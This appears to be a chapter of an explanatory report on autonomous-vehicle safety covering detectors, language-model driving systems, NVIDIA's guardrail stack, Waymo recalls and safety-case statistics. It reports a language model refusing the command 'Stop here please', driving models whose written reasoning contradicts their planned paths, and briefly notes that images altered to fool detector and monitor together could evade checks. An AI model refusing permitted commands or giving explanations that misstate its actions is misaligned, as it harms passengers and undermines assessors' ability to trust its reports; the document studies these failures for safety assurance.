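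### Unfamiliar objects on real streets

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, tested methods on photographs of real roads with unexpected objects on them. They used an image generator to add objects such as penguins to street scenes, then trained a detector to report such objects as an extra class. The table compares this detector with VOS, an earlier method that, like SMIRK's filter, assesses only the boxes a detector has already drawn.

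| Test set | Unfamiliar objects | Found by new method | False detections by new method | Found by VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 474 (85.2%) | 471 | 16 (2.9%) |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 419 (57.3%) | 1,222 | 291 (39.8%) |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 1,245 (64.6%) | 2,565 | 334 (17.3%) |

The new method is a clear improvement, but it still missed between 15% and 43% of the objects and made one to three false detections for each object it found. A car could not make an emergency stop for every detection. It could track an object over several images before reacting, but this would delay its response. RoadAnomaly is the least representative of the three sets because its pictures come from the web and not from a camera on a car.

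SMIRK's filter had an easier task because it only had to reject objects mistaken for pedestrians. Its perfect score on cubes and pyramids in an empty simulated landscape is weak evidence of how it would perform on real streets.

### Deliberately altered scenes

ISO 21448 and SMIRK's safety case both exclude deliberate attacks, and the design offers limited protection against them. If someone alters a scene so that the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to check and the filter never runs. If the alteration creates a false pedestrian, the filter helps only when the result looks unusual. False pedestrians can also get through without an attack, since a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a van would probably pass the filter. The radar provides some protection against false pedestrians because the car brakes only if there is a solid object on a collision course.

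Better monitors can still be vulnerable to attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues tested theirs only on naturally occurring images, and they acknowledge that an image altered to fool both of its networks could get past it. A developer who wants to claim protection against attacks therefore has to test the detector and the monitor together, against an attacker who knows how both work.

### After SMIRK

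Physical tests add difficulties that SMIRK's simulator left out. In *Pedestrian Emergency Braking in Ten Weeks* (2022), a real car approached a pedestrian at about 8 m/s, programmed to stop 5 metres away. It stopped safely, but closer to the pedestrian than in simulation. The distance measurements were noisy, and the brakes rapidly engaged and released. SMIRK avoids this rapid switching by always braking at full power, which would be unpleasant for passengers and risky in traffic.

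Other researchers have since extended SMIRK's data. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, adds groups of up to three people because the original scenarios, with one pedestrian each, represent city junctions poorly. The filter's thresholds and error rates would need new evidence for such scenes, since people in a group hide one another.

There is still a trade-off between false stops and missed pedestrians. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a braking monitor on simulated collisions. When a car ahead braked, the monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. When something crossed the car's path, it ordered braking in 26,276 of 34,663, or 76%. To limit false alarms, the monitor usually waits for several urgent readings in a row before ordering braking, and a target as small as a pedestrian produces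 them only when the gap is already short.

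## Language models and end-to-end driving networks

SMIRK's detector, which had 7.5 million parameters, could draw a box around a road worker, but the system could not represent that he was holding up a hand to stop traffic. Relating a gesture to the road works behind it takes far more capacity, and developers now look for it in networks with billions of parameters. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) tests how well four driving models with 4 to 34 billion parameters follow a passenger's instructions.

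Developers use language models for driving in two ways. Some use a general-purpose language model to turn the driver's spoken requests into commands for the car. Others build vision-language-action models, which plan the car's path from camera images and usually write out some reasoning as they do so.

### From camera images to a path

The chipmaker NVIDIA describes a model of the second kind in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It works in four steps:

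1. An encoder turns camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A language model trained on images as well as text continues the sequence with a short explanation, for example that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, uses all of this to plan the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for about the next six seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second.
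4. A simple motion formula converts the plan into 64 points on the road, which a conventional controller follows.

The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten small steps. During training it learns the direction from the random numbers to what a human driver did. If the random acceleration is 3 m/s² and the driver braked at 2 m/s², the difference is −5 m/s², so ten steps of −0.5 lead from 3 to −2. Different random starts can lead to different plans, such as passing a parked van on the left or waiting behind it. A network that predicted the average of those two plans might hit the van.

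The motion formula keeps the path smooth, but it models the car as a unicycle and has no term for tyre grip. A smooth bend of 40 m radius taken at 20 m/s needs 10 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road.

### What developers hope to gain

In a modular system, each module passes on only what its designers thought to include. If a pedestrian raises a hand but the perception module outputs only "pedestrian, standing, 20 m ahead", no planner, however large, can respond to the gesture. A network trained to produce a path directly from images can keep such details. Its language model has also learned from much material besides driving, so it may relate a sign to a situation that the driving data barely cover.

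NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, plus 700,000 video clips with explanations that tie each driving decision to something visible. Earlier datasets often contained vague advice to be careful, or explanations that mentioned events from later in the clip, which the driver could not have known about. On a set of difficult scenes, a model trained to produce explanations had an average path error of 0.87 m over six seconds, compared with 0.99 m for a model of the same size that output only a path. Both figures use the most accurate of six predicted paths, so they don't measure the error of the single path a car would drive.

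### Written reasoning as evidence

Large networks are hard to explain, and a readable explanation helps an assessor only if it matches what the car does. NVIDIA measured this match on a half-billion-parameter version of the model while adding rewards for different qualities in a final round of training.

| Rewards in the final training | Reasoning score (0 to 5) | Text and path agree | Close encounters |
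|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding the reasoning alone produced explanations that scored higher but matched the path less well. Even after the full training, about one explanation in six did not match the path. Some of these mismatches may be false alarms, because any explanation the matching rules cannot parse is counted as a mismatch. The higher reasoning score is also weak evidence that the explanations improved, since it comes from the same kind of automatic critic that supplied the reward.

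Agreement between a model's explanation and its planned path doesn't show that the explanation led to the path. Even a sensible explanation is much less useful for showing that a path is safe than a mismatch is for finding faults. In one such mismatch, a model wrote that the car would stop and then move off, but planned a path that ended halfway.

### Thirty spoken commands

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, assessed the other use of language models, in which the driver speaks and the model picks a command. The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, ran Talk2Drive, an open-source system. A speech recogniser, Whisper, transcribes the driver's words, and a language model selects a script that operates the vehicle.

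The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop's microphone, ten each for highways, intersections and parking, and repeated them with four language models. They compared the chosen scripts with those from Talk2Drive's keyword rules.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Same script as the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
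| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the language model alone | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

Feakins and colleagues stress that the last column measures consistency, not correctness. For example, the keyword rules mapped "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, and all four models did the same.

In one failure, a researcher said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. In another, Whisper transcribed "Slow down and move to the right lane" as an empty string, and Claude issued a command to change to the left lane.

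Feakins and colleagues claim only that such failures happen, since thirty commands are too few to show how often. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the refusal came from the oldest of them. The lane change is the more lasting problem, because even a better language model can't recover words it never received. However, a few lines of ordinary code could reject an empty transcript.

### Half a second at 30 m/s

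At 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, half a second of computing uses up 15 m of road. Suppose an obstacle is 90 m ahead, exactly the distance the car needs to stop at 5 m/s². After half a second only 75 m remain, so the car reaches the obstacle at

√(30² − 2 × 5 × 75) = 12.2 m/s, or 44 km/h.

The same calculation for other delays gives:

| Delay before braking | Road used | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
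| 0.1 s, as for Alpamayo-R1 | 3 m | 5.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 12.2 m/s |
| 1.8 s, the average with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55 m | 23.4 m/s |
| 3.1 s, the average with GPT-5.2 | 93 m | 30 m/s |

Delay also increases the safe following distance. In the highway rule that Prebet and colleagues proved, lengthening the reaction time from 1 to 1.5 seconds at 30 m/s adds 15 m to the distance a car needs to idle and 36 m to the distance it needs to accelerate.

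The last two rows exaggerate the practical danger because nobody should rely on a voice command for an emergency stop. Feakins and colleagues go too far in concluding that models which reason in text before answering are entirely unsuitable for vehicles. NVIDIA reports a latency of 99 milliseconds for its reasoning model in road tests. The York experiment covers general-purpose models in one voice-control system, where transcription alone took most of the time in the GPT-3.5 Turbo run.

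Its lesson about worst cases still applies. Gemini's longest delay was about six times its average, and a safety requirement has to cover the longest delay. Longer explanations take longer to write, so a developer must cap their length or have a fallback for when time runs out. *BLUE* (2026) instead adds a small gate to a finished driving model. The gate switches text generation on or off depending on whether it helps the driving.

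### What the provider and the vehicle maker can each assure

Feakins and colleagues divide assurance into upstream and downstream work. The model's provider, upstream, controls the training data and methods and can test for general problems such as harmful capabilities. The vehicle maker, downstream, can choose a model, test it on driving commands, write its instructions, add a monitor and supply a fast enough computer.

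This breaks the traceability between safety requirements and data that ISO/PAS 8800 relies on. A vehicle maker cannot trace requirements through web-scale data it has never had access to, and the provider cannot do so either because it doesn't know what a given command does in a given car. For example, the refusal to stop is a hazard in a moving car, but a provider's general tests might not count it as an error because declining a doubtful request is often reasonable in a chatbot.

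Open models give the vehicle maker more control because its engineers can retrain them on driving data. However, effects of the original training remain in the retrained model.

Plain-text instructions are the easiest safeguard to add. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the instructions for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 model read, "You are a driving assistant that generates safe and accurate actions." This wording may improve the output, but an assessor could not count it as evidence that the actions are safe.

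### Where the standards run out

In ISO/PAS 8800, value alignment means that a system's behaviour fits human values and what people intend it to do. The document covers the topic in a few short sections and suggests adversarial tests, robustness tests, an ethical framework, a written specification of values, and reward modelling, which trains a model on judgements of its output.

Feakins and colleagues tried to use these suggestions in a safety argument about delayed steering but could not complete the argument. Reward modelling is expensive and mostly controlled by the provider. A written specification amounts to instructions like the one above, which nobody has properly tested in safety-critical use. It is also unclear how a monitor would detect a misaligned command, since a refusal or a lane change can be correct in another situation.

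They also left the branch on response time, which rests on ISO 21448, unfinished because the models in the test were too slow. A faster model could complete that branch. For value alignment, however, the standard doesn't define what result would be sufficient.

### A second driving stack beside the network

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software runs two driving systems, or stacks, in parallel to avoid relying on the end-to-end network alone. NVIDIA describes one as a safety-certified perception and planning stack and the other as an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo. The company calls the safety system around them Halos.

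In NVIDIA's (2025) diagram, the end-to-end network proposes a plan, and the system checks the plan against safety guardrails and for anomalies or uncertainty. The car then follows either the validated plan or a fallback plan from the modular stack. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the same switch in January 2026. An evaluator returns control to a "simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026).

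On a test drive with NVIDIA's Ali Kani, the technology writer Ksenia Se learned that the second, rule-based stack predicts collision risks and can block an illegal turn. If the network finds a gap in traffic and plans a right turn at a red light where a sign forbids it, the rule-based stack detects the sign and blocks the turn. In June 2026, NVIDIA listed emergency braking, collision warning, lane-departure warning and blind-spot monitoring among the rule-based functions in its newer Halos software.

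The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car with DRIVE AV. Its system is Level 2, which means the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises and remains responsible. The planned robotaxis are Level 4, which means they need no driver within their operational design domain. Potter (*Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, 23 October 2026) reported that none of the European robotaxi, van and truck projects was yet running as a full commercial service. NVIDIA (2026) plans to start robotaxi services with Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027.

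The Alpamayo models that anyone can download are not production driving software. NVIDIA warns in a disclaimer, cited by Se, that they lack important sensor inputs and redundant safety mechanisms. Developers use them partly as teachers for smaller models that fit in a vehicle. The truck software company PlusAI compresses a 10-billion-parameter model into one with 500 million parameters, according to AutoConnectedCar's *NVIDIA Autonomous News* (2026). Test results for the teacher don't automatically apply to the smaller model, because it may have lost the rare behaviour that justified using the larger one.

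### What the rules cannot judge

The second stack can apply a rule only to what it has detected. The CLA has radar as well as cameras, which helps it detect solid objects, but reading a sign requires a camera. If low sun hides the sign from both stacks, the car still makes the turn.

Drivers sometimes have to break the usual rule, such as when a police officer waves them through a red light. The network may interpret the gesture correctly, but the rule-based stack would then stop the car from proceeding. Engineers could let the network override the rule, but then the car could run the light if the network misclassified a pedestrian's wave as an officer's signal.

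Excessive caution is also hard to catch with rules. A plan to wait indefinitely at a junction would pass every collision check, but it could provoke other drivers into risky overtaking. Se noticed slight ghost braking and hesitation during the drive.

The switch between stacks may be the weakest part. It depends on recognising when the network is likely to be wrong, and the standard methods that Zimmermann and colleagues tested on a person detector did little better than guessing. When the switch works, the stack with less capacity has to handle the strangest scenes. That is acceptable if the fallback is to slow down and stop somewhere safe. In NVIDIA's safety report, for example, the system responds to sudden heavy rain by handing control to the driver, or by stopping if it detects significant danger. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, and stopping in the middle of a junction can be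 dangerous.

Prebet and colleagues proved that braking was always a safe response for the highway controller under their assumptions. Certifying the second stack is valuable, but it doesn't prove that a safe response exists in every scene the network hands over to it.

### Larger and smaller models in the same tests

*Reasoning-VLA* (2025) compares models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that reconstructs real streets in simulation and puts another road user on a collision course. A run scores 5 if the car avoids the collision, and otherwise between 0 and 4, depending on how much the car slowed before impact.

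The larger model averaged 2.25, 9.3% above the smaller model's implied score of about 2.06. On recorded drives, its average path error was 0.23 m, 30.4% lower than the smaller model's, so safety improved much less than prediction. Both models also did badly in absolute terms. Every avoided collision scores 5, so the larger model avoided at most 45% of collisions.

NVIDIA tested the effect of model size only on recorded drives. Increasing the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters reduced the path error by 11%. In a separate comparison, *Alpamayo-R1* reports an error of 0.955 m for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.908 m for one with 3 billion. Giving the smaller model the planned route lowered its error to 0.794 m, which helped more than the sixfold increase in size did.

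Closed-loop tests of the model covered 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. The car left the road in 17% of scenarios without reasoning and 11% with it. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scenario, which NVIDIA reports as a 25% reduction. Telling those two rates apart reliably would take roughly 5,300 scenarios per model. The distance driven between events that were the car's own fault hardly changed, at 0.86 km without reasoning and 0.87 km with it.

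How the model produces its path seems to matter more. With size and training data held constant, switching from generating the path token by token to having the action expert correct it step by step raised that distance from 0.59 to 1.27 km.

Two studies give mixed evidence on whether larger language models improve driving. *MindVLA-U1* (2026) trained one design with language models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and found that better language performance did not reliably bring better driving. It used only about 2,000 training sequences, and the paper explicitly declines to conclude that scale doesn't help. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) found that models with 8 billion parameters generally beat those with 2 billion in tests at all-way stops. However, an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically on such junctions far outperformed NVIDIA's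 34-billion-parameter model.

### The dispute over scale

Optimists think that rare situations are the main remaining cause of failure, and that large models have enough general knowledge to handle them. Huang argues that a rare situation breaks down into ordinary ones that the car can already handle. If that is right, more capacity and data would solve the problem, and hand-written modules would only hinder the system.

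The danger often comes from a combination of factors. The additive tyre model also handled braking and cornering well enough separately but failed when they occurred together on a slippery road. A large network can represent such interactions, but someone still has to show that it learned the right ones.

On the opposing view, scale makes matters worse. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 units, so a proof for a network with billions of parameters is far out of reach. Engineers cannot inspect such a network as they inspected the tyre-noise prototypes, and its written reasoning does not reliably indicate its path. They must therefore rely mostly on testing, which is weakest for the rare events at issue.

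Both views could be correct, since a larger model may be safer but harder to prove safe. The second view currently has better support. The improvement on NeuroNCAP is real but small, and the improved model still crashes in most of the test scenarios. To make a convincing case for scale, researchers would need to compare several sizes of the same model, trained on the same data, over thousands of rare closed-loop scenarios. They should also include runs with the rule-based stack switched on, because a larger network adds little safety if it mainly avoids crashes that emergency braking would have prevented.

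## Robotaxi recalls and the evidence from public roads

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its automated driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was driving about two million more each week that October, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency.

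A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to file a recall with NHTSA, even if the repair is a software update to cars it still owns. Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. In two cases, involving school buses and freeway construction zones, similar incidents continued after Waymo had installed a fix.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay there until the signals end. Other states have similar laws. These are the main dates in Waymo's case:

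| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software that it later recalls |
| 22 September 2025 | First known incident |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked, covering 2,895 vehicles |

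NHTSA began its investigation after a media report from Atlanta. A Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and along its left side, close to children getting off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The driving system has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on while the bus's signals were still active. The feature predated the release and, according to Waymo, had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The fix prevents the system from prioritising clearing the way over the requirement to stay stopped.

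The Austin school district counted 19 violations. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated the software (TTNews, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so some of those cars may have been running the old version. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped driving at school times, as requested. According to Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025), the company said when it announced the recall that it believed the updates had meaningfully improved performance.

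The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gave a preliminary account of the January incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March 2026.

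Changing how the software ranks its priorities cannot correct a person's wrong answer. A wrong "no" could kill a child, whereas a wrong "yes" delays a taxi. Porsche's tyre-noise component reported "dry" only when several sensors agreed, and a comparable rule here would require more than one worker to answer "no" before the car moves.

### Whether the bus fix worked

NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed its software fix, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The period after the fix was also much longer, so the incident rate may still have fallen. For example, if there were 15 incidents in the nine weeks before 17 November 2025 and 25 in the 50 weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.7 to 0.5, or by 70%. The real change could be larger or smaller.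 NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

A lower rate would not be enough to show that the fix was adequate. The repair failed if the later incidents came from the same conflict between priorities. If they came from wrong remote answers or misread signals, the repair may have worked even though the car still lacked a reliable way to handle school buses. NHTSA is asking both whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Its query is a request for information, not a finding against Waymo, but it could lead to another recall.

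Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Citations are a weak measure of reliability, because somebody has to record the violation and decide to issue a ticket. The period since March also includes the summer holidays. The public figures also use different criteria for what counts as a failure. In Austin, the district documented 19 violations, while NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from the district.

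### Construction zones and closed lanes

In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed off a freeway lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events.

Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It updated their software between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better, give those zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more often.

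Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or injury. That makes eleven incidents in six weeks, compared with thirteen known events in the five and a half weeks from 11 April to 18 May. The recurrence shows that the June update had not solved the problem. The similar counts don't prove that the update had no effect, because the two recalls describe the problem differently, and calculating a rate would require the number of freeway miles or, preferably, the number of construction zones the cars encountered.

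In mid-November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson said that the freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. According to The Machine Record, a register of such incidents, the DMV's reasons included three entries near Burlingame and a car that tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle during a traffic break, in which police deliberately slow or hold up the traffic behind them. On 18 November, Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the suspension as voluntary.

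The next day, Waymo filed a new closed-lane recall covering 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. The company is still working on a permanent remedy, and for now the cars stay off freeways. This restriction narrows the operational design domain. It is much easier to verify than a retrained network, because anyone can check whether a car is on a freeway, but it also removes a useful part of the service.

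### A police officer's signals

On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over its cars' behavior at intersections where a person directs traffic. The recall came after a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished the software update for this problem on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

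An officer's signal to stop still applies after a passing lorry hides the officer. To respond correctly, the system has to remember the signal it detected several seconds earlier and combine it with the current scene. A network with memory could still get this wrong, for instance if its training data contained few examples of officers disappearing from view. The public accounts do not establish which kind of network was involved, or whether a network was at fault.

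### What the filings leave open

The right action in each of these cases depends on how several things in the scene relate to each other. A bus waiting to move off normally has priority, but its flashing lights reverse what the car should do. The car also has to give cones more weight than an apparently clear lane. An earlier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. The defect as described begins after the car has detected the water, so the problem was in how the car responded.

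It is unclear from the filings whether the networks were too small to represent such relations. In the school-bus case, Waymo linked the behaviour to a new prediction method that interacted with an older feature. It did not specify whether the prediction network lacked capacity, its training data lacked waiting school buses, or somebody had set the priorities badly in ordinary code. In the construction case, Waymo attributed the behaviour to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognize the zone, so the fault could have been in planning, perception, or both. The separate field for the cause is blank on both forms.

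Engineers could tell whether failures come from a model that is too small or from missing inputs or data by comparing its error rates on training data and new data, as with the steering networks. Outsiders have neither error rate, so they cannot judge whether a remedy such as adding more examples of school buses would help.

If Waymo's account of the school-bus recall is right, the feature for clearing the way was already in the cars when the fleet passed 100 million miles, and it became dangerous only when another part of the software changed. Evidence about a component can therefore become outdated when other software changes, even if the component itself stays the same.

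### Three hundred million miles without a death

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars cause at most one death per 100 million miles, which is slightly better than the average for US traffic. The reasoning for error-free test drives applies here too: at a target rate of r per mile, 95% confidence takes about 3/r miles with no deaths. With r equal to one in 100 million, that comes to 300 million miles. Any death raises the requirement:

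| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for the same claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |

A fleet driving two million miles a week would take almost three years to cover 300 million. Waymo's fleet has more than doubled since NHTSA estimated it at 2,000 cars in October 2025, so it may well have driven more than 300 million miles in total, though with many different versions of the software.

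The recalled August release was in broad use for about nine weeks, from mid-September 2025 until Waymo had replaced it everywhere. At two million miles a week, it drove about 18 million miles. Even if nobody had died, those miles alone would have shown with 95% confidence only that the release caused at most one death per six million miles, about 17 times the target rate. To claim more, Waymo has to argue that results from earlier versions still apply. That argument is often reasonable after a small change, but it can fail, as the August release shows.

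The calculation also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the claim covers. A car can drive millions of miles at night and on Sundays without meeting a school bus. To support a claim that the car wrongly passes at most one stopped bus in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses without a failure, no matter how many miles the car drives between them.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

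Serious crashes are more common than deaths, so researchers can use them to compare a fleet with human drivers much sooner. Waymo currently says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes, as Rivers reports. In December 2025, the company reported twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

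Such a percentage is less certain when it is based on fewer crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had one. That is a 95% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from about 72% to 99.9%. With 200 expected crashes and ten actual ones, the reduction is still 95%, but the interval is narrower, from about 91% to 98%. Both calculations treat the human crash rate as exactly known, although it is always an estimate.

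The choice of human baseline can shift the result in either direction. Human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, so including freeway miles in the human figure makes robotaxis that drive mostly in cities look worse than they are. Including human driving in heavy snow makes robotaxis look better than they are if they stay parked in those conditions. Serious crashes are the better category to compare because drivers often don't report minor ones. The human average also includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so it is an easier standard to beat than a sober, attentive driver in a modern car.

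Waymo calls its benchmarks statistically comparable, which suggests that it adjusts for some of these differences. Because the company has an interest in the result, outside researchers should be able to repeat the analysis with the same crash records and mileage. Even so, a reduction as large as the one Waymo reports would be hard to explain by the choice of baseline alone.

The recalls can be justified even if the crash figures are accurate. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour or the closed-lane incidents, so crash rates do not include these events. A car could repeatedly pass stopped school buses without a collision and still endanger any child who stepped out. NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). That case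 did not involve passing a bus, as far as the agency's summary shows.

### Writing doubts into the safety case

A safety case for a whole vehicle has to combine all this evidence and stay up to date as the software changes. An ordinary safety case sets out why the system is safe, which encourages its writers to collect support and overlook problems. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method also requires them to record defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim if true. The writers must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The method aims to reach a point where no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

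Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, apply the method to vehicles driven by end-to-end networks. The team comes from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a company that develops such networks. Each step of an Assurance 2.0 argument makes an abstract claim more specific, replaces a claim with an equivalent one, splits a claim into parts, calculates a result, or brings in evidence. A side claim explains why the step is valid.

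The claim "Waymo's cars are safe around school buses" might become "since the update of 17 November 2025, the cars stay stopped until the bus's signals end". The evidence would include the tests before release and the record since then. An invented list of defeaters could begin like this:

| Doubt | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Cars have passed stopped buses since the update | The cause of each incident, and the failure rate per encounter before and after the update |
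| A remote worker can wrongly report that the signals are off | A rule that the car stays put while its own detector reports active signals |
| A later release could bring the fault back | A set of school-bus tests that every release must pass |

The first doubt defeats the claim as written, because a single confirmed incident contradicts it. Waymo could replace the claim with one about rates, for example that its cars pass stopped buses less often than human drivers do. Its safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall. The weaker claim might well be true, given that five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin, but the company would then have to defend it openly as the standard for driving near children. Recording the defeater prevents a team from switching to the weaker claim unnoticed.

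Chen and colleagues also try to make safety cases complete. They divide the work into requirements, testing and post-deployment, and split these into 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage, the safety case has to cover six factors: people, tools, methods, materials, measurement and the organisation around them. This gives 90 combinations of stage and factor to check for problems. The post-deployment stages come from ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification for the safety of automated driving systems, and require developers to update the safety case after each change.

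The grid is a good prompt because it would direct an assessor to the remote worker's training and the wording of the question, which a review of the network alone could miss. But the paper goes too far in presenting it as a way to identify a complete set of safety arguments, because a team can fill in all 90 cells without considering a car that calculates it is blocking a school bus.

### Generating the rare cases

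A team can also search for such cases before they happen on the road. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Developers look for unknown unsafe scenarios, and when they find one, they change the system or restrict its use until the scenario is safe.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, automate the search with two language models that run on a laptop:

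1. The first model receives a description of the system, its surroundings and its safety requirements, and writes four scenarios in a fixed format.
2. A second model from a different developer criticises them, and the first model revises them. With one model doing both jobs, the researchers noticed that it tended to confirm its own work.
3. A simulator runs each scenario and counts crashes and completed tasks.
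4. If the system does badly, for example with more than 24 crashes, the first model writes similar scenarios to explore the weakness. Otherwise it receives a list of recent scenarios and has to write something different.

The researchers then group the failures and look for triggering conditions. Each result comes with the exact layout that caused it, so engineers can repeat the test after a repair and use the result in the safety case. Hodge and colleagues report that the method finds more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods.

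The system under test was a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles, and each scenario consisted of the positions of the tiles and obstacles. Road scenarios would also need moving vehicles, signals, traffic laws and people who react to the car. A language model has probably learned enough about school buses to propose a scenario in which a car waits in front of one, but the simulator would have to reproduce the bus's movements well enough to trigger the faulty prediction. The simulation would have to be broader still to include a remote worker who gives the wrong answer.

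Generated scenarios cannot replace road miles in the calculation above, because the models are designed to produce unusual cases. If a car fails in 30 of 100 generated scenarios, its failure rate on the road could be one per thousand miles or one per billion. The method is useful for finding faults and checking repairs. After the April and May incidents, for instance, developers could have tested the June update on many different generated scenarios with cones, closed ramps and police vehicles. Waymo did not describe in its filing how it tested the update.

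### Who decides whether the cars may drive

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and do not need a safety agency's approval before selling them. NHTSA acts mainly when it suspects a defect. Waymo tends to file software recalls after it has already updated its cars. It had finished installing its updates for school buses, the June construction-zone problem and manual traffic control before it filed the corresponding recalls. The filings created a public record of the defects and gave NHTSA something to test later.

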